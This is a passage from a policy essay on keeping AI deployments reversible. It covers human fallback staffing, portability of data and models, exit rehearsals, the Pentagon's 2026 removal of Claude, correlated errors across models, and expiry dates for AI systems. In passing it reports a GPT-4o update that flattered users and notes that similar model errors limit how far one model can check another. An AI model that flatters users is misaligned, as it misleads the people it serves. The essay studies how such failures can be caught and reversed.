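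In Battu's numerical example, γ is 2, η is 4 and ρ is 1. With no AI, *s* is 0.85, and with full use it falls to 0.25, which sends capacity towards zero. If the organisation stops using AI when capacity has fallen to 0.10, people gain capacity at a rate of 0.031 and lose it at 0.015, so it recovers. If the organisation waits until capacity is 0.02, they gain it at 0.0013 and lose it at 0.003, so capacity keeps falling even without AI.

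The tipping point is about 0.05 if the organisation stops using AI completely and 0.29 if it only halves its use, so in this model a partial cut fails much sooner than a complete one. Below the tipping point, giving up AI is not enough for recovery, and the organisation also needs something else, such as retraining or mentors from elsewhere.

Battu did not fit the model to data, and the result depends on γ. If γ were below 1, capacity would recover smoothly once AI use fell. The evidence from the Norwegian doctors does not settle the question, because their skill had not collapsed. Still, an office that waits to see whether skill returns by itself is relying on an assumption it could have tested earlier with only a few weeks of work without AI.

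### Choosing a fallback and paying for it

The simplest fallback is a permanent stream of claims that people decide without AI. If the larger office leaves a share *h* of its claims to people, the number of caseworkers it needs is

$$100h + 20(1-h) = 20 + 80h$$

Leaving one claim in five to people therefore takes 36 caseworkers, 20 for those claims and 16 for the rest. That gives up 16 of the 80 salaries saved, or a fifth. In general, leaving a given share of claims to people gives up the same share of the savings.

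If the AI stopped, 36 caseworkers could decide 3,600 claims a month, enough to meet the floor of 3,000 with six people off sick. A stream of one claim in eight would cost ten salaries and meet the floor only if nobody was absent. Neither option comes close to the old service. Getting from 36 caseworkers back to 100 would take 18 months on the earlier assumptions about recruitment and training.

If a computer chooses the human-decided claims at random, they also serve as a holdout group, which helps to raise the chance of discovering harm in time. In the earlier calculation for an organisation undecided about adopting, reversibility was worth 54 per cent of the system's yearly benefit multiplied by that chance. Spending a fifth of the benefit is therefore worthwhile if the chance is above 37 per cent.

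The office could also keep its fallback in other forms:

| Form | Extra salaries a year | Claims it could decide in the first month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent stream with its own staff | 16 | 2,000, or 3,600 if the other staff can still work unaided | Only 20 people stay in practice |
| Permanent stream with staff rotating through it | 16 | 3,600 | Staff may bring habits from their work with AI |
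| One day a month without AI | Almost none | 2,000 | Too few people to meet the floor |
| 80 former caseworkers on call | About 6, plus retainers | 6,000 if half of them come | They have other jobs, and their knowledge goes out of date |

These figures assume that everyone works at the old speed, which is optimistic for the first month. The cost of the reserve assumes that each former caseworker returns for four paid weeks of practice a year. The reserve could decide the most claims for the money, but only if people come when called, so a drill should include calling them in. Relying on rehiring the same workers after a stop would be much riskier.

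A day without AI causes little disruption because the AI can clear the backlog the next day. The 20 remaining caseworkers would decide about 95 of that day's roughly 480 claims, and the others would wait a day longer. Running such a day is a good way to find broken equipment, but it cannot make up for having too few people.

The permanent stream is the best foundation because it keeps procedures up to date and retains people who can train others. A modest reserve could then add staff more cheaply than expanding the stream would. Given the Polish result, any staff rotation should probably be in blocks of several months. Rotation also keeps work in the human stream from becoming a job with no prospects that the best caseworkers avoid.

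### Legal rights to a human

Some laws already require organisations to keep people available. EU Directive 2023/2673, which member states had to apply from 19 June 2026, covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, for example online. If a firm uses online tools such as chatbots, consumers have the right to obtain human intervention on request before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The person who responds must be able to help in the language of the pre-contract information.

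This gives a customer someone to talk to, but it does not require the firm to keep the service running without AI. A firm could comply with a small team that looks up every answer in the same AI system. The EU's general data protection law has a similar gap. It gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions, but one person who reviews complaints cannot take over thousands of cases.

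The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies using "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable, and give people affected by a decision timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. By April 2026, an agency had to meet these requirements, obtain a waiver or stop using the system.

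M-25-21 gives agencies a reason to maintain a fallback, because an agency that may have to stop a system needs something to replace it with. However, it does not set staffing or service levels for that fallback. The 2024 memorandum it replaced went further in one respect, by requiring agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human alternative where practicable. Neither memorandum would bind a state-run benefits office, and a federal one could comply with M-25-21 and still lack the 30 caseworkers it needs to meet its floor.

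### When the AI does the job better

As AI improves, a human fallback may give people worse service than the AI would, and keeping staff's skills up may mean giving some people that worse service every day. For example, Zhou cites a review of 44 colonoscopy trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it.

Suppose a clinic does 1,000 examinations a year and leaves a fifth of them unaided to keep its doctors in practice. Each year it will miss adenomas in 16 patients that it would have found with AI. If the doctors' unaided detection would otherwise fall by about a fifth, as it did in Poland, that loss of skill would mean missing adenomas in another 77 patients during a full year without AI. The unaided examinations therefore prevent more misses than they cause only if the clinic has more than a 21 per cent chance each year of losing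 its AI for a full year. This assumes that they fully preserve the doctors' skill, which they may not, since the Polish doctors' detection fell while they were still doing some examinations unaided.

Few clinics face odds like that, so this one should find a way for doctors to practise that harms patients less. They could practise on recorded examinations, or look first and have the AI check for anything they missed before the patient leaves. Caseworkers could write down their own decision before they see the AI's, and pass any disagreement to a colleague. The office should keep the first decision on record, because the final one no longer shows what people would have done without AI.

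Whether a minimum non-AI service is worth keeping depends on what would happen to people if the AI stopped and there were no fallback. A claimant who waits six weeks for a caseworker is worse off than one who gets an answer in a day, but much better off than one who gets no answer. The benefits office should therefore keep a fallback even if it falls well below the AI's standard, because people who cannot pay their rent cannot wait for the supplier to fix the software.

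The evidence that the AI is better also matters. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against AI-assisted colonoscopy in 2025, because the evidence about its effect on cancer and deaths was of very low certainty. Finding more adenomas is probably good for patients, but it is not the outcome they care about most. People can miss a value error when the measured outcome differs from the one that matters most, as happens at the benefits office, where the AI is faster but caseworkers do better on the badly described claims.

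The argument for a human fallback is weakest where people can safely wait until the AI returns, or where unaided people would do more harm than a pause. Sometimes people could not do the work at all. For example, bank staff cannot check a million card payments an hour by hand. A bank that had to stop its AI fraud detector would need a different fallback, perhaps fixed spending limits in ordinary software and a few staff to help customers whose payments were blocked.

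## Keeping data, models and contracts movable

An organisation that stops using an AI system may hand the work to another supplier's system or return it to people, and whoever takes over needs the old system's records and instructions in a form they can use. Suppose the benefits office finds its error, signs with a new supplier, and then learns that the old supplier stored four years of decisions as scores that only its own software can interpret. The new supplier has to start almost from nothing, and nobody can work out which claimants the old system wrongly refused.

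### What the office needs to take with it

The office should settle a format and a contract term for each item before it signs, while it can still choose a different supplier. The CSV and JSON formats mentioned below are plain text that almost any software can read.

| Item | Usable format | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Source data, such as claim forms and letters | Original files, plus a CSV export with every field explained | The office owns the data and can export all of it at any time |
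| Decision logs | One JSON record per decision, with the date, model version, material read, answer and reason | The supplier delivers a copy every month |
| Prompts and instructions | Dated plain text, with a note of why someone added each line | The office owns everything written for it, including by the supplier's consultants |
| Test sets | Past claims with verified answers, stored outside the supplier's system | The supplier may not train on them |
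| Fine-tuning data, the extra examples used to adapt a model | JSON pairs of claim and decision, with the rules that raters followed | The office may use the examples to train any other model |
| Agent workflows | Ordinary code, a list of permissions, and a written account of what each step should achieve | The office may run and change the code after the contract ends |
| Users' stored histories | Dated messages and saved preferences in JSON | Users can export and delete their own histories |

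The monthly delivery of decision logs matters because a supplier in a dispute or going bankrupt may be slow to hand anything over. A log that reads "refused, score 0.31" also does little to explain why the man who wrote that he was "managing" got no money.

Prompts, the written instructions a model receives with each task, are easy to copy but may not work with a different model. An instruction to "refuse if the form does not show need" might lead one model to ask for more evidence and another to refuse outright. The supplier may also add instructions that the office never sees, so the contract should require the supplier to disclose any that affect decisions.

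Agent workflows are harder to move. A workflow that opens a claim, looks up the local rent and drafts a letter depends on the supplier's tools and on passwords and permissions in several other systems. If the office has written down what each step should achieve, another team can rebuild the workflow even if it can't use the code.

### When the model cannot move

Suppliers of leading models rarely give customers the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. An office that wants to be sure of keeping its model can choose an open-weight one, whose developer publishes the weights, but the office then needs suitable hardware and people who can run the model.

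With a closed model, the office can negotiate for time instead. The contract can guarantee access for a fixed period after either side gives notice. It can also require the supplier to place the weights in escrow, where an independent company holds a copy and releases it if the supplier fails. Escrow is of little use to an office that couldn't run the model itself.

The office can also record how the model behaves. It might run the model on 2,000 fixed claims and save the answers to compare with a successor's. It shouldn't require the two sets to match, because the old model's answers include errors. It should also check that the contract allows this use, since some suppliers restrict how customers may use a model's output to develop other models.

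### Keeping old versions

Sometimes the office will want to return to an earlier version of the same model, as OpenAI did when its GPT-4o update turned out to flatter users. The contract should therefore let the office choose a dated version, and require the vendor to give notice before changing it and to keep the previous version running for a set period after each update. The office should also save the instructions and workflow code it used with each version, because nobody will have tested the old model with the new instructions.

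In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to keep those models available to customers, because the cost of doing so rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. A customer who needs to be able to roll back within a day therefore still needs a contract that requires the provider to keep the old version running.

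Preserved weights could be more useful for remedying past harm. If an analyst discovers the benefits office's error after four years, the supplier could rerun the original model on the original forms, with small changes in wording, to find claimants whose refusals depended on how they wrote. This requires someone to have kept both the model and the forms.

Rolling back to an earlier version fixes an error only if an update introduced it. The benefits system has had the same error since its launch, so every earlier version has it too.

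### Rehearsing an exit

An exit rehearsal tests whether people outside the supplier can rebuild the service from what the office holds. The office asks the supplier for a full export on an ordinary day and gives it to a team that has never worked on the system. The team loads it into another supplier's model without asking the old supplier for help. Every question the team cannot answer goes on a list of things to fix.

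The team then tests the rebuilt system. The test claims should include the 300 or so badly described ones that the office needs to check its error ceiling, with correct answers that it knows from telephoning the claimants. The office should also ask the people who approve new systems how long they would take. The result might look like this, with invented figures:

| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Export the files and check that they are complete | 2 |
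| Adapt the instructions and rebuild the workflows | 10 |
| Test on past claims | 4 |
| Obtain security and legal approval | 16 |
| Switch over in stages | 8 |
| Total | 40 |

If the contract obliges the supplier to continue for only 13 weeks after notice, the office would have no complete AI service for the other 27 weeks of the exit. It should either negotiate a longer period or shorten the exit, first by getting a second supplier approved in advance, which would cut 16 weeks.

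A long period of continued service also has a drawback, because the faulty system would wrongly refuse about 92 more people over 40 weeks unless the office sent the badly described claims to caseworkers in the meantime.

A full rehearsal every two years and a test export every six months would probably be enough for an office this size. The export should happen more often because it takes little work, and because someone may add a new kind of record that the export leaves out.

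### What the law requires

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to an organisation, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and pass it to another. The right applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract. It does not cover processing necessary for a public task, so claimants at a public benefits office would usually not have it. European regulators also interpret it as excluding conclusions an organisation draws about someone, such as a score. Because the right belongs to individuals, the office can't use it to get its files back from a supplier.

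The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, is more useful to the office. It covers customers who switch between cloud services, which probably include many AI systems that suppliers host. The contract may not require more than two months' notice to switch. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible, and must keep the service running meanwhile. The customer may extend this period once, for as long as it considers appropriate, and then has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. Suppliers may charge no more than their own costs for switching, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all.

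These rules have gaps that matter for AI. A customer's right to export data does not cover the supplier's trade secrets or intellectual property, so the customer can take its prompts and logs but not a closed model. The ban on switching charges does not cover services that a supplier has mostly custom-built for one customer, which might include the benefits system. A supplier may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter duties for some customised services under older contracts and for smaller suppliers, so a buyer should check whether those changes have become law.

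The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22 in April 2025, alongside its memorandum on high-impact AI. M-25-22 directs federal agencies to guard against dependence on one supplier when they buy AI, through terms on data portability, knowledge transfer, and clear licensing and pricing. Suppliers need an agency's explicit consent to train commercial AI on its non-public data. The memorandum does not require agencies to rehearse leaving a supplier, and it excludes national security systems.

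### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense had to leave Anthropic, a major AI supplier, in 2026, and its experience is the best public test so far of how long an exit takes. According to Scientific American, Anthropic's Claude was until recently the only large language model publicly known to operate on the Pentagon's classified systems. The software company Palantir had built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported in March that Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the platform.

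According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 2 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)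 reports that by mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief was saying it would take more than a month just to start replacing the tools in use for operations in Iran.

A Reuters report in Air Force Times described why replacing Claude might be slow. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Many users preferred Claude to the alternatives. Some staff delayed replacing it because they were still using it to build workflows, and developers did not want to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. An information chief at one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the two sides would settle. Other staff complied and did some of the tasks they had used Claude for by hand in Microsoft Excel.

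On 10 September, just after the deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). They also described Claude as part of Maven. If that late use went through Maven, Michael's account was wrong. But the report gives no separate date for Maven, so the sources may have been describing other systems among the last 10 per cent.

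Even by the official account, the exit took just over seven months and missed its deadline by about a month. That is much faster than Saunders estimated, but he was talking about certification, and the department has not published how it tested the replacements. It is unclear whether the 90 per cent refers to systems, users or amount of work. The last few systems to move can be the hardest, so an inspector should ask for a list of those systems instead of a percentage.

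Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better. Both men had reasons to present the move as a success, and neither gave measurements. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also excluded supply chain work and the tasks Anthropic refuses to do (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*). His answer leaves open whether the department still uses Claude for anything else.

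The department had advantages that a benefits office would lack. Several large companies wanted to replace Anthropic, and the order came from the top. Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help with the removal, according to the California court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the department required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months. An exit plan should not depend on this much cooperation from the supplier.

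Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. If a second model had already been approved on the classified networks, the department could have started moving work to it in the first week. The department also didn't know everywhere Claude was in use, since it had to order contractors to assess and report their reliance on it. The benefits office could keep a list from the start of where its model is in use.

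The court cases that followed show that keeping an old version protects a customer from unwanted changes only until the customer needs a newer one. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a version of Claude that the military had already installed. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, nevertheless upheld a separate exclusion of Claude on 25 September, partly because Anthropic trains each new version and the department cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the ruling. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

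### When the supplier leaves

A supplier can also end the relationship. On 28 August 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. Cursor makes software that helps people write code, and its new owner, SpaceX, develops the competing Grok models. OpenAI proposed a shut-off date of 12 November, which gave Cursor 76 days' notice.

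76 days would be 29 weeks shorter than the benefits office's rehearsed exit, so its caseworkers would need to cover the gap with their non-AI fallback. The Data Act's switching rules would be little help, because they are for customers who choose to leave.

The office may also have no direct contract with the company that develops its model. Any Cursor customers who relied on OpenAI's models through Cursor still faced the change, although they had not sold anything to SpaceX. A buyer should therefore ask its supplier how much notice the model's developer must give, and whether a change of ownership at either company would shorten it. The supplier cannot reliably promise a year's notice if it receives only two months itself.

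### Errors that move with the work

Portability lets an organisation switch AI suppliers, but it doesn't let it stop using AI. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with some open-weight models, according to Sankar in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Switching was enough for a dispute over contract terms, but it might not fix an error in a model's values, because the new model may have the same error.

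Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four possible answers, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. So the best available replacement for a model may fail on the same cases.

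In the medical triage example from *Sense and Sensitivity*, an uncertain tone changed the advice of four of the five models. A clinic that switched from one of those four to another would not have helped the patient.

The 60 per cent figure can't be applied directly to benefit claims, because two systems that both wrongly refuse a claim have always given the same wrong answer. The office needs to know how many of the old system's errors the new one repeats. It can measure this by running the new system on the claims of the 480 people whom the old one wrongly refused over four years.

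Suppose the new system wrongly refuses 288 of them, and one in a hundred of the other badly described claims. Over a year, it would repeat 72 errors and make 39 new ones, for a total of 111, compared with 120 before. If the two systems' errors had been unrelated, the total would have been 40. After a 40-week exit, the office would wrongly refuse only nine fewer people a year. It might not notice the repeated errors, because a test that used only claims the old system had decided correctly would show an error rate of one per hundred, just within the ceiling.

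With the same overlap, a second model used to check the first could catch at most 40 per cent of its wrong refusals.

Some of this overlap comes from the task itself, since both systems read only the form. If the office fine-tunes the new system on the old one's decisions, the new system will learn the old one's mistakes and the overlap will grow. The office should remove those decisions from the training data, or at least correct any it knows are wrong. It should also have someone telephone the people whose forms are unclear.

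## Setting expiry dates and making renewal a real decision

An organisation with a working fallback and a usable copy of its records can stop using its AI system, but nobody has to consider doing so while the system seems to work. At the benefits office, the system stays in use unless someone gathers evidence against it, persuades the director to stop it and is willing to take the blame if queues grow. A sunset clause would reverse this default by ending the office's permission to use the system on a set date, such as 30 June 2029, unless the director renews it. The system's supporters would then have to make the case for keeping it.

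Legislatures use expiry clauses mainly for extraordinary or controversial measures, such as the restrictions they imposed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) note that expiry can be automatic or can depend on a vote. If it depends on a vote, the measure stays in force unless legislators vote to end it.

### Designing the clause

The office first has to choose what expires:

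| What ends | What happens if nobody acts | How the system could carry on anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The deployment | The system loses access to claims and payments | Staff restore its access without a proper renewal |
| The contract | The supplier stops providing the service | The office signs a short extension, or buys the same model elsewhere |
| The legal permission | Using the system becomes unlawful | Users ignore the law until someone takes them to court |
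| The budget | Nobody can pay the licence fee | A manager pays it from another budget |

The deployment is the best thing for a single office to put an expiry date on, because it is what affects claimants. The contract should end at about the same time. If the contract ran for another two years, an office that let the deployment expire would be paying for a system it could not use, which is a strong reason to renew.

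The length of the term depends partly on how long it takes to leave. In the office's exit rehearsal, moving to another supplier took 40 weeks, so with a three-year term the director has to decide whether to renew by about month 26. If the only alternative were a return to caseworkers, which would take two years, the director would have to decide on launch day under a two-year term.

The term also has to allow for harm that appears slowly. If refused claimants can take five years to lose their homes, a three-year term will end before those losses appear. The office could still use three-year terms and rely mainly on telephone calls to refused claimants for the first renewal. For the second renewal, which the director would decide early in the sixth year, the office could also require tenancy records for people refused soon after launch.

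Gangur (2025), in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, distinguishes clauses that depend on a date from more complex ones that depend on a condition. The office might add a condition that its permission ends if the supplier replaces the underlying model. It should still keep the date, because a condition works only if somebody notices it has been met.

Before launch, the office should write down what evidence a renewal requires and what happens if that evidence is inconclusive. Otherwise the system's supporters can argue that nobody has proved any harm, which shifts the burden of proof back to the people who want to stop using it. A reasonable rule would allow one short extension, with no expansion, after a first inconclusive review and end the deployment after a second.

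The director can decide whether to renew, but somebody else should assess the evidence. The supplier and the manager who bought the system both have reasons to find that it works. The reviewer should be able to publish the findings without their approval.

Finally, the office needs a substitute service that is ready on the day the system ends. Without one, the director will have to renew the system, whatever the review finds.

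### How good the reviews have to be

If each review has a chance *p* of catching a real error, the chance that at least one of *n* reviews catches it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the office has a 30 per cent chance of catching an error at each review, it catches 83 per cent of errors by the fifth review, compared with 23 per cent if the chance is 5 per cent. Reviewing twice as often does not make up for the lower chance, since ten yearly reviews at 5 per cent would catch only 40 per cent of errors, while five reviews at 30 per cent, held every two years, would catch 83 per cent over the same ten years.

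A few more hours' work can turn a poor review into a fairly good one. About one in a hundred of the people the benefits system refuses should have been approved. A reviewer who telephones five refused claimants at random has a 5 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them. The chance rises to 30 per cent with 35 calls and 95 per cent with 300, which would take one caseworker about five weeks. The reviewer would still have to notice that the two or three wrong refusals had something in common.

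The formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching an error, which is false if reviewers use the same method every time. Suppose their method has a 60 per cent chance of catching each error in one half of the total and no chance of catching any in the other half. The average chance of catching an error at the first review is still 30 per cent, but after five reviews it is only 49 per cent. Reviewers who read the same forms as the AI could hold 20 reviews without learning about the man who wrote that he was "managing". The office should therefore change the method from one review to the next, for example by calling claimants in one and comparing tenancy records in another.

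### Whether expiry dates end anything

Governments have often renewed temporary powers or made them permanent. In 2001 the US Congress put an end date on many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made most of them permanent. It renewed the others repeatedly until March 2020, when they lapsed because politicians could not agree on new terms. Investigators could still use them in cases they had already opened.

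French police began using automatic number-plate readers in a two-year experiment in 2007, and an official order made them permanent in 2009, according to *Loi RIPOST, quand Nuñez attaque* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against police surveillance. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026), an official opinion for the French government on a policing bill, also warns about the growing number of measures that governments justify by exceptional threats and later make permanent or extend in stages.

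Texas has had more success with expiry dates. A 1977 law abolishes most state agencies on a set date unless the legislature continues them. A commission with its own staff reviews each agency beforehand, usually every 12 years. The legislature has continued most agencies but has abolished dozens. The commission may not deserve all the credit, because closing a minor licensing board is politically easier than giving up a police power. But it may help that the reviewers do not work for the agency under review and start well before the deadline.

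Temporary laws can also fail to produce useful evidence. Ranchordás (2021) argues in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* that poor design makes it hard to tell what effects an experimental rule had. The legislature then reaches the end date knowing little more than it did at the start, as happened in France.

### France's AI video surveillance experiment

In May 2023, France authorised police and transport operators to use AI on surveillance video at large sporting, recreational and cultural events, ahead of the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software looks for events that the government has listed in advance, such as an intrusion or an abandoned object, and alerts a person who decides what to do. The law forbids facial recognition. It made the permission temporary, but the end date has moved twice:

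| Date | What happened | End date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Parliament authorised the experiment | 31 March 2025 |
| April 2025 | The Constitutional Council struck down an extension that Parliament had voted for | Already passed |
| February 2026 | Parliament voted to reopen the experiment | 31 December 2027 |
| August 2026 | A new policing law, known as RIPOST, extended and widened it | 31 December 2030 |

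The original law also required an independent evaluation. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) found the software generally satisfactory at detecting intrusions and crowd density. Its results were uncertain for crowd surges, uneven for abandoned objects and guns, and very poor for fires and people who had fallen. Its alerts led to very few police or security interventions. The committee concluded that the system was of limited but real practical use and that, as tested, it did not infringe civil liberties.

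The experiment was too short to settle much more than that. The law allowed 22 months, but the tests that committee members attended ran only from March 2024 to early January 2025. Most of the evidence concerned one supplier's software. The system was less useful during the Olympics than at other times, and of limited value wherever many police were already present. The committee also struggled to measure how many events the software had missed.

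The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it, and saw several reasons to extend the experiment. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, also called a verdict premature and gave that as a reason for an extension. This is a fair argument for one more trial, provided the new one is better designed. But if inconclusive results always lead to an extension, a badly designed experiment can go on indefinitely.

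The expiry date did have some effect. The Constitutional Council rejected the first extension because it was unrelated to the transport bill to which Parliament had attached it. The permission then lapsed for more than ten months, for this procedural reason and not because anyone had decided to drop the system. In a later debate on reopening the experiment until the end of 2027, a speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale defended that date by saying that an experiment is not meant to go on forever.

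The second extension is much harder to justify as a response to evidence. According to the Conseil d'État, Parliament adopted the 2027 date on 5 February 2026, and by 19 March the government was already proposing 2030. Parliament approved the longer term more than a year before the second evaluation report, which the government had planned for September 2027.

The RIPOST law also allows the software to be used in and around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. The Conseil d'État accepted the 2030 date partly because this wider use added new factors to evaluate. By that reasoning, a government can get more time for an experiment by expanding it.

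Two members of the evaluation committee later took opposite sides. Laurent Nuñez had represented the Paris police on it, as one of ten members from the services that used or supported the technology. As interior minister, he defended the second extension and called the software "indispensable", according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. Sandra Regol, a Green member of parliament, had been one of the committee's independent members. When the government moved to restore the 2030 extension to the bill, she joined Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues in proposing to keep the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the system worked. The committee itself had left politicians to decide whether to end the system, extend it or make it permanent.

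Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council limited each authorisation for a permanently exposed site to three months, although the authorities can renew it. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) objects that they could keep renewing it for as long as the threat lasts, which could make surveillance at some sites almost permanent. The interior ministry had not published the list of sites by early October, so nobody can yet tell how often this will happen. An inspector could check whether each renewal contains new evidence or repeats the last one.

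### The April 2026 deadline for US agencies

Memorandum M-25-21 set an expiry date of 3 April 2026 for US federal agencies' use of any high-impact AI that neither met the memorandum's minimum standards nor had a waiver. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies said or published around that date.

Some agencies did stop using systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to the stage before deployment, and filled in the required information for the 90 still in use. The State Department retired one. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued everything that fell short, but did not say how many systems that was.

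Other agencies escaped the requirements by relabeling systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant is not necessarily used for important decisions. But when an agency can relabel its own systems just before a deadline, somebody outside the agency should check the new labels.

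Several agencies missed the deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact system. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not published updated lists and did not answer FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers identify people from photographs. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

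According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, the memorandum tells agencies to "safely discontinue" AI that does not comply. The agency must carry out that instruction itself, so its system could keep running if it did nothing. At the benefits office, the system's access to claims should therefore expire automatically, and someone outside the project should control whether it is restored.

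Agencies made little use of waivers. They can waive a requirement when meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* also mentions yearly certification, and JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that agencies must disclose their waivers publicly. FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review requirement, even though it did not class the tool as high-impact.

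The small number of waivers is not good evidence of compliance, because an agency can keep using a system without one by relabeling it or missing the deadline. An inspector should count all the ways a system can stay in use without meeting the standard.

### What uncertainty costs

Suppliers and staff may invest less in a system that could end in three years. If adapting the software to the benefits office costs the equivalent of 30 salaries, a supplier that expects ten years of business can recover that at three salaries a year, while one that can count on only three years has to recover ten a year. The system saves the office 40 salaries a year, so the office would still save money, but a project with smaller savings might not go ahead.

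Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, argues that some temporary uncertainty may be needed to keep laws in step with society, and that this can provide more certainty in the long run. The office can reduce the uncertainty for suppliers by publishing its renewal criteria before they bid and by deciding well before the end date. It could also agree to pay the supplier a fixed share of any unrecovered costs if the contract is not renewed. The office should set that money aside at launch, because a director who has to find the money in the third year may renew to avoid paying.

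Losing some of this investment does no harm, because the office will find it easier to leave the system if other departments hesitate to build their own services on something that may end.

### When the safeguard expires first

An organisation can mistakenly put an end date on the safeguards around an AI system instead of on the system itself. Suppose the benefits office approves its AI system indefinitely but funds the telephone calls, the comparison group and the fallback drills for three years. In the fourth year the system runs without them. Each budget decision might look reasonable, particularly if the checks have found nothing, but the office has lost its best chance of noticing the error.

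France could face a version of this problem. After the RIPOST law extended the experiment, La Quadrature du Net asked whether the committee that Parliament created to evaluate the software would continue. If it does not, the software will still be in use after the committee has ended.

Ending a legal permission can also remove safeguards without stopping the use of the technology. The Comité d'évaluation reported that some French local authorities and private organisations were still using AI on surveillance video outside the experiment, where its special rules did not apply. The benefits office should therefore make its permission to use AI depend on the checks. If the calls or the drills stop, the system should lose access to new claims until they resume.

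## Carrying out a reversal

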